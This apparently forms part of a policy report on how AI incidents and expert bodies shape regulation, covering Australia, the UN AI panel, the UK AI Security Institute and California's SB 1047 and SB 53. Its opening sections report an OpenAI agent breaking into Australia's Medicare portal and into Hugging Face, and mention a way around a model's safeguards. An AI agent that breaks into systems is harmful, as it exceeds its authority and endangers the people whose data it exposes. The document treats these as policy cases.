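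Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York for the UN General Assembly, told reporters the breach was "unacceptable" and criticised OpenAI's delay. His deputy, Richard Marles, also condemned the breach but described its impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Their statements are compatible, since a break-in that does little damage can still be serious as a precedent.

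Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) framed the breach by comparison, listing it after several of Australia's worst data thefts, including one that exposed the personal and health information of 9.7 million people. Nobody is known to have lost personal data in the Medicare case, so it was new because an AI agent had broken in.

Experts demanded faster reporting, tests of how agents carry out their tasks, and more money for Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). On 10 November, Albanese accepted every recommendation of a government review. He promised mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that can evaluate models and impose significant penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI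 breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament in October that they would welcome reporting laws, which made mandatory reporting easier to adopt. The government will also consider new criminal offences and intends to introduce its bill in 2027.

### Do incidents drive regulation?

Australia offers the best evidence that news coverage and incidents bring a technical question before the public. By December 2025 the government had abandoned a plan for mandatory safeguards and decided to rely on existing law, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Less than a year later it wanted a regulator that could impose penalties.

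But much of that change came before the government knew about the breach. In July 2026 Albanese gave a speech on new safeguards, and GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) described plans to legislate a digital duty of care. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the government was already preparing AI laws for 2027. Although the agent had broken into the website in June, even OpenAI had not identified the breach in July, so the speech could not have been a response to it.

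The details of the policy are better evidence that the incident had an effect. In July, Andrew Charlton, speaking for the government, wanted existing agencies to share responsibility for AI safety, according to an article on the website of independent MP Kate Chaney (2026). By November the government had chosen a single regulator, on the advice of a review held only because of the breach. The incident therefore probably changed the law's contents, and perhaps its timing, but not whether Australia would legislate.

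Other cases fit the claim less well:

| Event in 2026 | Official response by the end of November | Already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Export controls for 18 days; no new law | The government was already using export controls for other technology |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Calls in the House for faster action; no federal law | Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft |
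| Coxon's warning | No binding limit on development | Sanders and Casar had announced their ban |
| Medicare breach | Australia plans a regulator and mandatory reporting | Australia was preparing AI laws |

The size of the harm does not explain these differences. Washington acted fastest over a reported weakness that, by Anthropic's account, had harmed nobody, while a break-in at Hugging Face produced no federal law. Officials can use existing powers within days, but a legislature has to approve new ones. Governments have also regulated without such incidents. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and California passed its frontier law in 2025, before any of the events in the table.

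Timing alone cannot show what a government would have done otherwise. The effects of the September events are especially hard to separate because the wiki report, Coxon's posts, the superintelligence bill and the Medicare disclosure all came within three weeks. Politicians may also use an incident to justify something they already wanted, and a speech that cites the incident looks the same either way. A stronger test would compare drafts of a law from before and after an incident became known, or similar governments of which only one had been affected.

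Any such test would still miss undisclosed incidents. The Medicare breach had no political effect for three months because the government did not know about it, and the wiki episode might also have had no effect if outsiders had not reconstructed the deleted pages.

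## What do expert bodies do, and what makes them independent?

After an incident, the developer usually knows far more than anyone else about what its model did. OpenAI decided when to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. When Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Fable 5, outsiders could not check either account. Governments set up expert bodies partly so that someone can check such accounts independently. Such a body needs enough knowledge to question a developer, and people who disagree about regulation have to trust it.

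Expert advice is useful in a political dispute only if it is credible, relevant and legitimate. It is credible if the experts used sound methods and were free to report unwelcome findings. It is relevant if it answers a question that officials face, in time for them to use the answer. It is legitimate if governments and the public accept how the experts were chosen and think that people like themselves had a say.

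These aims can conflict. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments are more likely to accept an assessment they take part in, but that too much involvement damages its credibility. He adds that scientists who work in complete isolation may write an excellent report that no government finds useful. Careful review also conflicts with speed, because it can take years and a frontier model may be out of date within months.

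Advisers also affect how many options a policymaker considers. The science policy scholar Roger Pielke uses the terms *issue advocate* and *honest broker* for roles that experts can take when values conflict and the evidence is uncertain. Tran and colleagues applied these terms to public comments on AI rules. Suppose a legislature asks how to reduce the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. An issue advocate might present only the case for licensing developers. An honest broker would set out licensing, audits, disclosure and tighter control of dangerous materials, with the evidence on each, and would explain where the choice depends on how much risk or cost people will accept.

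Both experts can be truthful, and an expert who advocates openly misleads nobody. Problems arise when legislators mistake an advocate's shortlist of options for the full range. An expert body can also narrow the options without recommending any, by choosing which risks to write about.

### Three bodies compared

The International AI Safety Report began at the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it and agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term home for the report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

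The UK government's rules for the first report, set out in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair, Bengio, the power to appoint the writers and the final say on scope and wording. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. Members who still disagree with a near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. In the second report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writers had full discretion. Civil society groups and eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also reviewed the text.

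The second report is narrower than the first. It covers "emerging risks" at the frontier, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the UN's new panel would deal with broader concerns. This focus makes it more relevant to someone writing a frontier AI law, but a minister who read nothing else might conclude that the risks it covers are the only ones worth regulating.

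| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Britain chose the chair, who appoints the writers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The institute hires its staff |
| Who supports it | Britain provides the secretariat, with the Canadian institute Mila | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; UN staff | British taxpayers |
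| Who sets the agenda | The chair, within the summit's mandate | The panel, within a mandate that excludes military AI | The institute, within a remit from ministers |
| Do governments approve the text? | No, but their nominees comment on drafts | No | The institute is part of a government department |
| How it records dissent | Footnotes or an appendix, under the 2024 rules | A general statement that members need not endorse every point | It reports its own tests, so it needs no joint text |
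| Access to models | Relies on existing research | Relies on existing research | Tests models, including unreleased ones, if developers agree |

The three bodies in the table have overlapping personnel. Staff of the AI Security Institute help run the Safety Report's secretariat. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the report. Agreement between the Safety Report and the UN panel is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups with different people and sources.

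Bengio also takes part in the public argument, and has warned since the launch of ChatGPT that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, dismisses such fears. Readers who side with LeCun therefore have a reason to ask how Bengio used his final say as chair of the Safety Report, and a published record of dissent would help to answer them. Bengio's public position does not make the report wrong, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

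The US government supported the first Safety Report but not the second. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. Their reasons are unclear. They may have objected to the contents, or they may have been avoiding international commitments in general, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

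### How the UN appointed its panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United States let the AI resolution pass without a recorded vote, but at the same meeting it demanded one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

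Despite the consensus, governments disagreed about the panel's independence. According to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups wanted to limit technology companies' involvement, yet four of the 40 members chosen work mainly for large American technology firms. Governments also failed to agree on detailed working rules, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to decide much of its own procedure.

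More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places on the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. In drawing up his list, the Secretary-General weighed expertise, discipline, region and gender, and took account of nominations from governments. No country could have more than two members. This design favours political legitimacy, because a government in Africa or Latin America can find experts from its own region on the panel. It need not reduce credibility, because there were about 65 applicants for each place, but the panel is not simply the 40 leading specialists in frontier AI.

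The General Assembly appointed the 40 on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

The United States objected mainly to the UN's role. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also warned it against trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so the warning makes more sense as a worry about how governments might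 later use its findings. Two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, citing the expert's reported links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, which the resolution had not settled.

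### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. It had about three months to write its preliminary report before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its members met in person for three days and online more than 60 times.

The report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) centers on what it calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may have only weak evidence, but if they wait, it may be too late to intervene. The Safety Report used the same idea in February, and the UN panel cites that report as a source.

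On frontier AI, the panel found that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also listed questions it could not answer with confidence. For example, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but researchers still poorly understand how large the risk is and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence of how well they work.

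Supporters of stricter rules can quote the panel's findings on loss of control, and opponents can quote its findings on the thin evidence that rules help. One might expect this from an honest broker. But the research the panel reviewed was too weak to rank the options, so it could only widen the list.

The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but in places the report comes close to prescribing it. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The suggestion is mild, and the report says the platform would complement existing summits and standards bodies. Still, UN staff support the panel, and a government that already thinks the UN has exceeded its role would notice that the UN stands to gain from the suggestion.

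### The criticism from Umeå

Two days after the Geneva meeting began, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized the report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel had asked for trust without showing how it protected its independence, though they did not accuse it of serving anyone's interests. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating a panel.

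One complaint was about undisclosed interests. The report names its donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they attached, and it contains no declarations of interest by individual members. The UN's *FAQ*, which predates the criticism, partly answers it by saying that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. But a declaration that only officials can read does not let outsiders judge whether, say, a member employed by a technology company helped write the passage on that company's products.

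Some other scientific bodies disclose more than this, and some disclose less. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of individual declarations, and that the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The critics want the AI panel to publish full declarations and to set up a committee that can make members withdraw from a subject.

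They also objected that the panel had smoothed over disagreement. Its report represents a "broad consensus" and does not commit any member to every point. Forty experts from different countries and disciplines must have disagreed about a good deal, and the mandate covers disagreement as well as consensus. The report does record that forecasts of AI's economic effects diverge because researchers make different assumptions, and that experts dispute whether AI interfered in certain elections. But readers cannot tell whether the panel itself was split 38 to 2 or 21 to 19 on a given finding, which would matter to a legislator deciding how far to rely on it.

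The objection about evidence is harder to answer. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own models, but its claims about capabilities relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. It could hardly have avoided this, because it had three months and reviewed only existing research, and developers run many of the relevant tests and decide which results to publish. It could, however, have marked which claims an outsider had checked and which rested only on developers' statements.

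The Umeå researchers are less convincing when they argue that frontier AI and catastrophic risk got more space than everyday harms and inequality, and that this reflected the research interests of prominent members. The report has substantial sections on human rights, children, languages and the economy. They are right, however, that the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its subjects.

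Funding and staffing also affect independence. The panel's secretariat acknowledges that it could not have worked without its donors, so losing one could be serious. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled contributions that no government can tie to a particular result, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, governments did not want to entrust the panel to that office alone, and staff from other UN agencies now take part.

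The panel has some protections. The UN's *FAQ* states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the editors who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government. The panel can still adopt clearer procedures before its next annual report, which, according to Mila, will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

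### Should governments approve the text?

Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports, as they can at the IPCC. The available documents suggest that they cannot. The panel claims full discretion over the content, and according to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel's findings need no UN review or approval.

At the IPCC, scientists write the full assessment, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments can press for softer wording where they dislike a sentence, but once they have accepted every line, they will find it awkward to dismiss the summary as the work of activists. No government has approved the AI panel's report this way, so any of them can ignore it with little political consequence.

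Approval is also slow. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, IPCC assessments take six to seven years, and those of the equivalent body for biodiversity take about three. Disputes between governments have made the IPCC's approval sessions harder. A seven-year assessment of AI finished in 2026 would have started in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. A frontier AI report that waits for governments to endorse it may therefore describe models that people no longer use.

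The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the panel publish faster through working groups. Each group would report on its own subject, update its findings six months later, and release preliminary drafts as soon as it approved them. Outsiders could then find errors before the annual report came out, but newspapers might treat a draft as the panel's settled opinion.

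### What the British institute can see

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute can test a model before release, without waiting for developers to publish. This gives the British government first-hand evidence that neither of the two reports can provide.

The AI Security Institute is formally much closer to politicians than the UN panel is. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), then the minister in charge, told a parliamentary committee that "security" better described its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A minister could make that change with an announcement, whereas redirecting the UN panel would take agreement among many states.

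The institute is well funded. DSIT, its parent department, plans to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, which comes to £240 million for the final four years. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced a further £120 million in October 2026. That is equal to half of the four-year total. The equivalent American agency gets about $10 million a year, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint.

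Public money frees the institute from commercial pressure, but it still needs the companies' voluntary cooperation. Many of its more than 100 technical staff came from AI companies or safety organisations, often for lower pay, and they work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Developers would probably not share unreleased models without such agreements, but the agreements also mean that a scientist who finds something alarming cannot simply tell the public.

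In September 2026 the institute's access to new models became uncertain. Anthropic had already withheld the latest version of its Mythos model without explanation. Then the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A British official confirmed the request. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

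The timing was embarrassing for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was at the UN that week to promote the institute as a leader in AI safety. He wanted Britain to act as "honest brokers" between countries, meaning a trusted go-between rather than an adviser who widens the options. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest models after working with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

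The interruption was short, and British officials played it down. But it showed that an institute that tests unreleased American models needs the companies to agree and the US government not to object. The extra £120 million does not remove that weakness. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand information from developers by law. The UN panel went ahead despite an American vote against it, because scientists can review published research without the US government's permission.

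### Do experts change anyone's mind?

Even a body with good access and strict rules may have little effect if each party chooses its own experts. In the United States, the two parties seem to draw on largely separate research. In a study not specific to AI, Furnas and colleagues examined the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and by think tanks aligned with either party. Tran and colleagues report that both sides cited only 5% of these papers.

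The figure sounds damning, but some separation would occur by chance. Suppose there are 10,000 relevant papers and each side picks 500 at random. They can expect to share

500 × 500 / 10,000 = 25 papers.

Together they would have cited 975 different papers, so the overlap would be 25 / 975, or about 2.6%, even without political bias. These numbers are invented, and real committees tend to cite well-known papers, which should raise the overlap. The best comparison is with two committees of the same party. If their overlap is far above 5%, politics is probably affecting which papers committees cite. Committees may also cite different papers because they study different subjects.

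Both parties claim to have science on their side. In a 2021 memorandum, the Biden administration told agencies to base decisions on the best available evidence. The Trump administration withdrew the memorandum four years later and issued its own order on "gold standard science". Appealing to evidence in general evidently does not settle which evidence counts. This is a particular problem for AI, where much of the research is very new. In the public comments that Tran and colleagues examined, 42% of citations to research articles were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Universities and companies cited preprints at similar rates after adjustment for other differences, so an official could not avoid unreviewed work by ignoring comments from industry.

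Officials may also cite evidence without acting on it. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often cite comments to build a record they can defend in court. A legislature could likewise praise an expert report in a preamble and still do what it had planned.

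Expert influence on ordinary voters is harder to judge from events. The polls showed no clear shift after Jacob Coxon's warning, but he was one former employee, and people may respond differently to a panel. People who approve of expertise in general, as respondents in Wisconsin did, may also reject a finding they dislike.

A survey experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would randomly assign participants to groups that read the same finding about a frontier risk, with each group told that it came from a different source (the UN panel, the British institute or an AI company) or given no source. They would then compare the groups' support for a specific rule, such as yearly audits, among Republicans and among Democrats. Some participants should also read that the president had called the panel an overreach, and others that two eminent scientists disagreed about the finding, because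 few voters will hear from an expert body without also hearing from its opponents.

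## Can an expert group settle a political dispute? California from 2024 to 2025

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill by Senator Scott Wiener and asked three experts how the state should regulate instead. A year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. Many of the lobby groups were also the same both times, which makes it easier to distinguish what the experts changed from what politicians changed without them.

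### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The first bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training a model, a developer would have had to put safety and cybersecurity measures in place and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. An independent auditor would have checked compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set audit standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether their customers meant to train a covered model.

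Penalties rose with the size of the model, according to a July analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could owe up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained on $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalty would be $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeat offence.

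OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all opposed the bill. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that critics in Silicon Valley called it a threat to innovation and said some of its requirements were technically infeasible. They also objected to the new liability, the shutdown duty and the checks on cloud customers. Several California members of Congress, including the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models.

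Supporters included Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who thought the risks were serious enough to justify legal duties. Two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom to criticise the company for opposing the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Each side had a poll that supported its position. The AI Policy Institute, the advocacy group, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. In July 2024, 59% were in favour and 20% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that small startups could be fined tens of millions of dollars for not following the orders of state bureaucrats, and that companies might leave California. In that poll,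 28% were in favour and 46% against. The institute's question left out the bill's costs, and the Chamber's left out catastrophic harm. The Chamber's question also warned of fines for small startups, though few of them could have spent $100 million on training a model.

Many respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so each poll mostly measured reactions to its own description. Californians' general views of AI were divided enough to make either result plausible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom's experts later wrote, reports that in a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

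In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill regulated both too little and too much. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress, but he first wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI's capabilities and risks were developing.

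### The working group

Newsom chose three people to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

Li had opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 article for *Fortune*, arguing that it would hurt academic research and openly shared models. That September, she was one of 17 researchers who signed the statement *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Chayes and Cuéllar did not sign it, but Rishi Bommasani, one of the working group's two lead writers, did, as did three of its five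 senior advisers. Supporters of SB 1047 therefore had some reason to expect the group to advise California to wait.

The group sought a wider range of views on its draft of 18 March 2025. Commenters included Bengio and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can meaningfully estimate the risk from future AI.

Newsom had asked for an empirical analysis, but the group ran no tests or surveys. It based its account of AI's capabilities and risks largely on the International AI Safety Report and added evidence from companies' reports on their models. It then compared AI with earlier technologies. Tobacco companies had publicly cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer while their own research confirmed it. ExxonMobil's scientists had forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company called such forecasts speculative. The group concluded from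 these cases that governments should rely on an industry's expertise but have outsiders check its claims, an approach it called "trust but verify".

The choice of cases favoured that conclusion. The group looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and its shorter examples (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) are all regulatory successes. A case where an early rule blocked a useful technology for little gain would have tested the argument harder. Some commenters on the draft made the related point that AI companies had published far more about their risks than tobacco companies ever did.

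The group received more than 60 comments, with academia, industry and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. Some critics wanted precise definitions of an "adverse event", and others doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI at all. Everyone who commented on computing thresholds thought they had significant flaws, but some considered them necessary anyway. The final report, published on 17 June, took no position on any bill. It criticised rules based only on computing power more strongly than the draft had, and advised the state to define reportable incidents narrowly at first so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones.

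The final report also included new evidence of risk. OpenAI had written in April that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to a model in May because it could not rule out that they were needed. This evidence came from the developers themselves, and the group cited an index that gave major developers an average score of 31% for transparency about how they reduced risks.

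### How much evidence does a law need?

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, based his case for waiting on *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology makes possible. A model adds little risk if it repeats instructions for making a pathogen that a search engine can also find, but it might add a lot if it can correct an amateur's mistakes in the laboratory. Casado argued that discussion of marginal risk was still largely hypothetical, and that governments should keep to existing rules until researchers understood it. A law aimed at the wrong danger imposes real burdens for little benefit, and it may be hard to repeal.

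Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the existing evidence is biased because companies disclose selectively and harms that are hard to measure get less study. A record without accidents can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries had earlier used calls for more proof to delay action.

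Casper and colleagues distinguished two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what a developer may do with a model, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. *Process* regulation governs how the developer works, for example by requiring it to document risks, much as a food company must print nutrition facts. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the documents and incident reports would supply the missing evidence. Without such a rule, a company may avoid writing down a danger for fear that a court will later see the record.

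They listed 15 process rules and checked which ones governments had adopted by February 2025. The United States fully met one, by having a government AI institute, while the European Union fully met nine.

The distinction between disclosure rules and limits on conduct is useful, but SB 53 blurs it by penalising developers for breaking their own published frameworks. Casper and colleagues were too quick to call the cost of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. That may be true for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the trade groups that lobbied on SB 53 objected to fines of up to $1 million for what might be a clerical error.

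They also criticised the September 2024 statement for not disclosing that five of its authors had commercial ties to AI. One was Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs. Another was Percy Liang, who became a senior adviser to the working group. The group's report identifies both only by their posts at Stanford. Readers could reasonably have wanted to know about these ties, but the ties do not seem to have led the group to favour delay in its report.

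The working group mostly agreed with Casper and colleagues about what to do next. It accepted Casado's test of marginal risk, but it counted modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, as well as observed harm. It also recommended disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting as ways to produce more evidence, and cited Casper and colleagues in support. The group pointed out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. The comparison is limited, because physicists understand nuclear explosions well enough to calculate their effects, while AI researchers disagree about both the likelihood and the timing of a catastrophe.

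All three leaders of the working group then signed a revised version of the statement in *Science*. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts could prompt governments to gather more evidence. So the academic dispute had narrowed considerably by the summer of 2025. Most of those involved could support rules that made companies disclose information, even if they still disagreed about rules that would stop a model's release.

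### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Months before the report was finished, Wiener had introduced SB 53 as a shorter bill on whistleblowers and public computing power for research. The state Senate passed that version 37 to 0, so the vote is not evidence of support for the transparency rules, which Wiener added in July after the report came out.

| | SB 1047 | Working group's report | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
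| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Do not rely on computing power alone; be cautious about company size | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Testing | Risk assessment and independent audit; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Evaluation by outsiders, with legal protection for researchers | Developers choose their own tests and publish summaries |
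| Liability | Penalties of up to 10% of computing costs, then 30%; damages | No proposal | No new liability for harm; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's duties |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No proposal | No requirement |
| Transparency | Redacted safety records open to the public | Disclosure on data, safety, security, testing and effects on society | Published safety framework and a report on each new model |
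| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Consider including contractors, and dangers that break no law | Protection for employees who work on safety risks, but not for contractors |

The experts' main contribution was a different purpose for the law. SB 1047 would have let the state prevent a dangerous release, while the report concentrated on giving the state and the public enough information to judge one. The group left out the ban on unreasonable risk, the shutdown duty, the liability for harm and the new board without arguing against each one, and Wiener did not restore them in SB 53. For a short time in July, SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final text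 omits that requirement.

The group also asked for things the legislature never adopted. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose where they got their training data or how people use their models. It also lacks the legal protection the group wanted for independent researchers, whom companies can ban from their services for testing a model's safety without permission.

In July the Assembly's privacy committee had moved the bill closer to the report by adding yearly independent audits, citing the group's support for outside evaluation. The audits would start in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. By September the bill no longer required them. The committee explained that month that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors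 lost their whistleblower protection. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they used internally, and could send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead. The Attorney General lost the power to update the definition of a large developer, and the Department of Technology could only recommend changes to the legislature. That made the law harder to adapt, although the experts had stressed that thresholds must be easy to change.

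Legislators also narrowed which incidents must be reported. The July version covered any theft of a model's weights, but the final law covers a theft only if it leads to death or injury. This fits the experts' advice to start with a narrow list, but the state will learn less from near misses. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) warned in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the higher threshold might hamper governments' ability to deal with future harms. Scott Singer had been the other lead writer of the experts' report.

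Both sides used the report to argue over the revenue threshold. The experts had written that computing power alone was a poor guide to risk. The committee cited this when it added a threshold of $100 million in yearly revenue, which the September amendments raised to $500 million. But the experts had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that warning in opposing the bill. Both readings had some basis, since the report also said that a revenue test might suit a law meant to protect startups.

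The trade groups stretched the meaning of another passage much further, claiming that the experts had warned against the level of disclosure in SB 53. In the quoted passage, the experts wrote that developers can safely publish general information about risks but should take care with details of specific vulnerabilities. SB 53 requires only summaries of internal risk assessments, sent to the state in confidence.

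### Why did SB 53 succeed?

The legislature had also passed SB 1047, so the main question is why Newsom signed the second bill. Four explanations are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

The record is mixed on whether the experts' authority settled the dispute over SB 53. If it had, the bill would have followed their report even where the industry disliked it, and opponents would have found the report hard to argue with. The bill did take its general approach from the report, and Anthropic mentioned the working group when it endorsed the bill. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as enacting the recommendations of Newsom's own experts, which would have made a second veto awkward. But the legislature dropped the audits, and opponents quoted the parts of the report that suited them. Newsom and the experts had also warned that large models were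 not the only dangerous ones, yet the law he signed kept SB 1047's computing threshold, covered only large models, and placed most duties only on large companies.

A second possibility is that SB 53 passed because it required less of companies. It had none of the provisions that opponents disliked most, which were new liability for harm, a shutdown duty and a power to block a release, and Wiener weakened it again just before the final votes. It is less clear that this softened the opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies thanked Wiener for the changes, but their official position in September was the same as in July, to oppose the bill unless he amended it further. The committee had also approved the stronger July version by 10 votes to 0, so Wiener may not have needed the late concessions to get the bill through the legislature. They make more sense as a way to win over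 the governor, whose complaint about strict standards hardly applied to a law that lets companies set their own.

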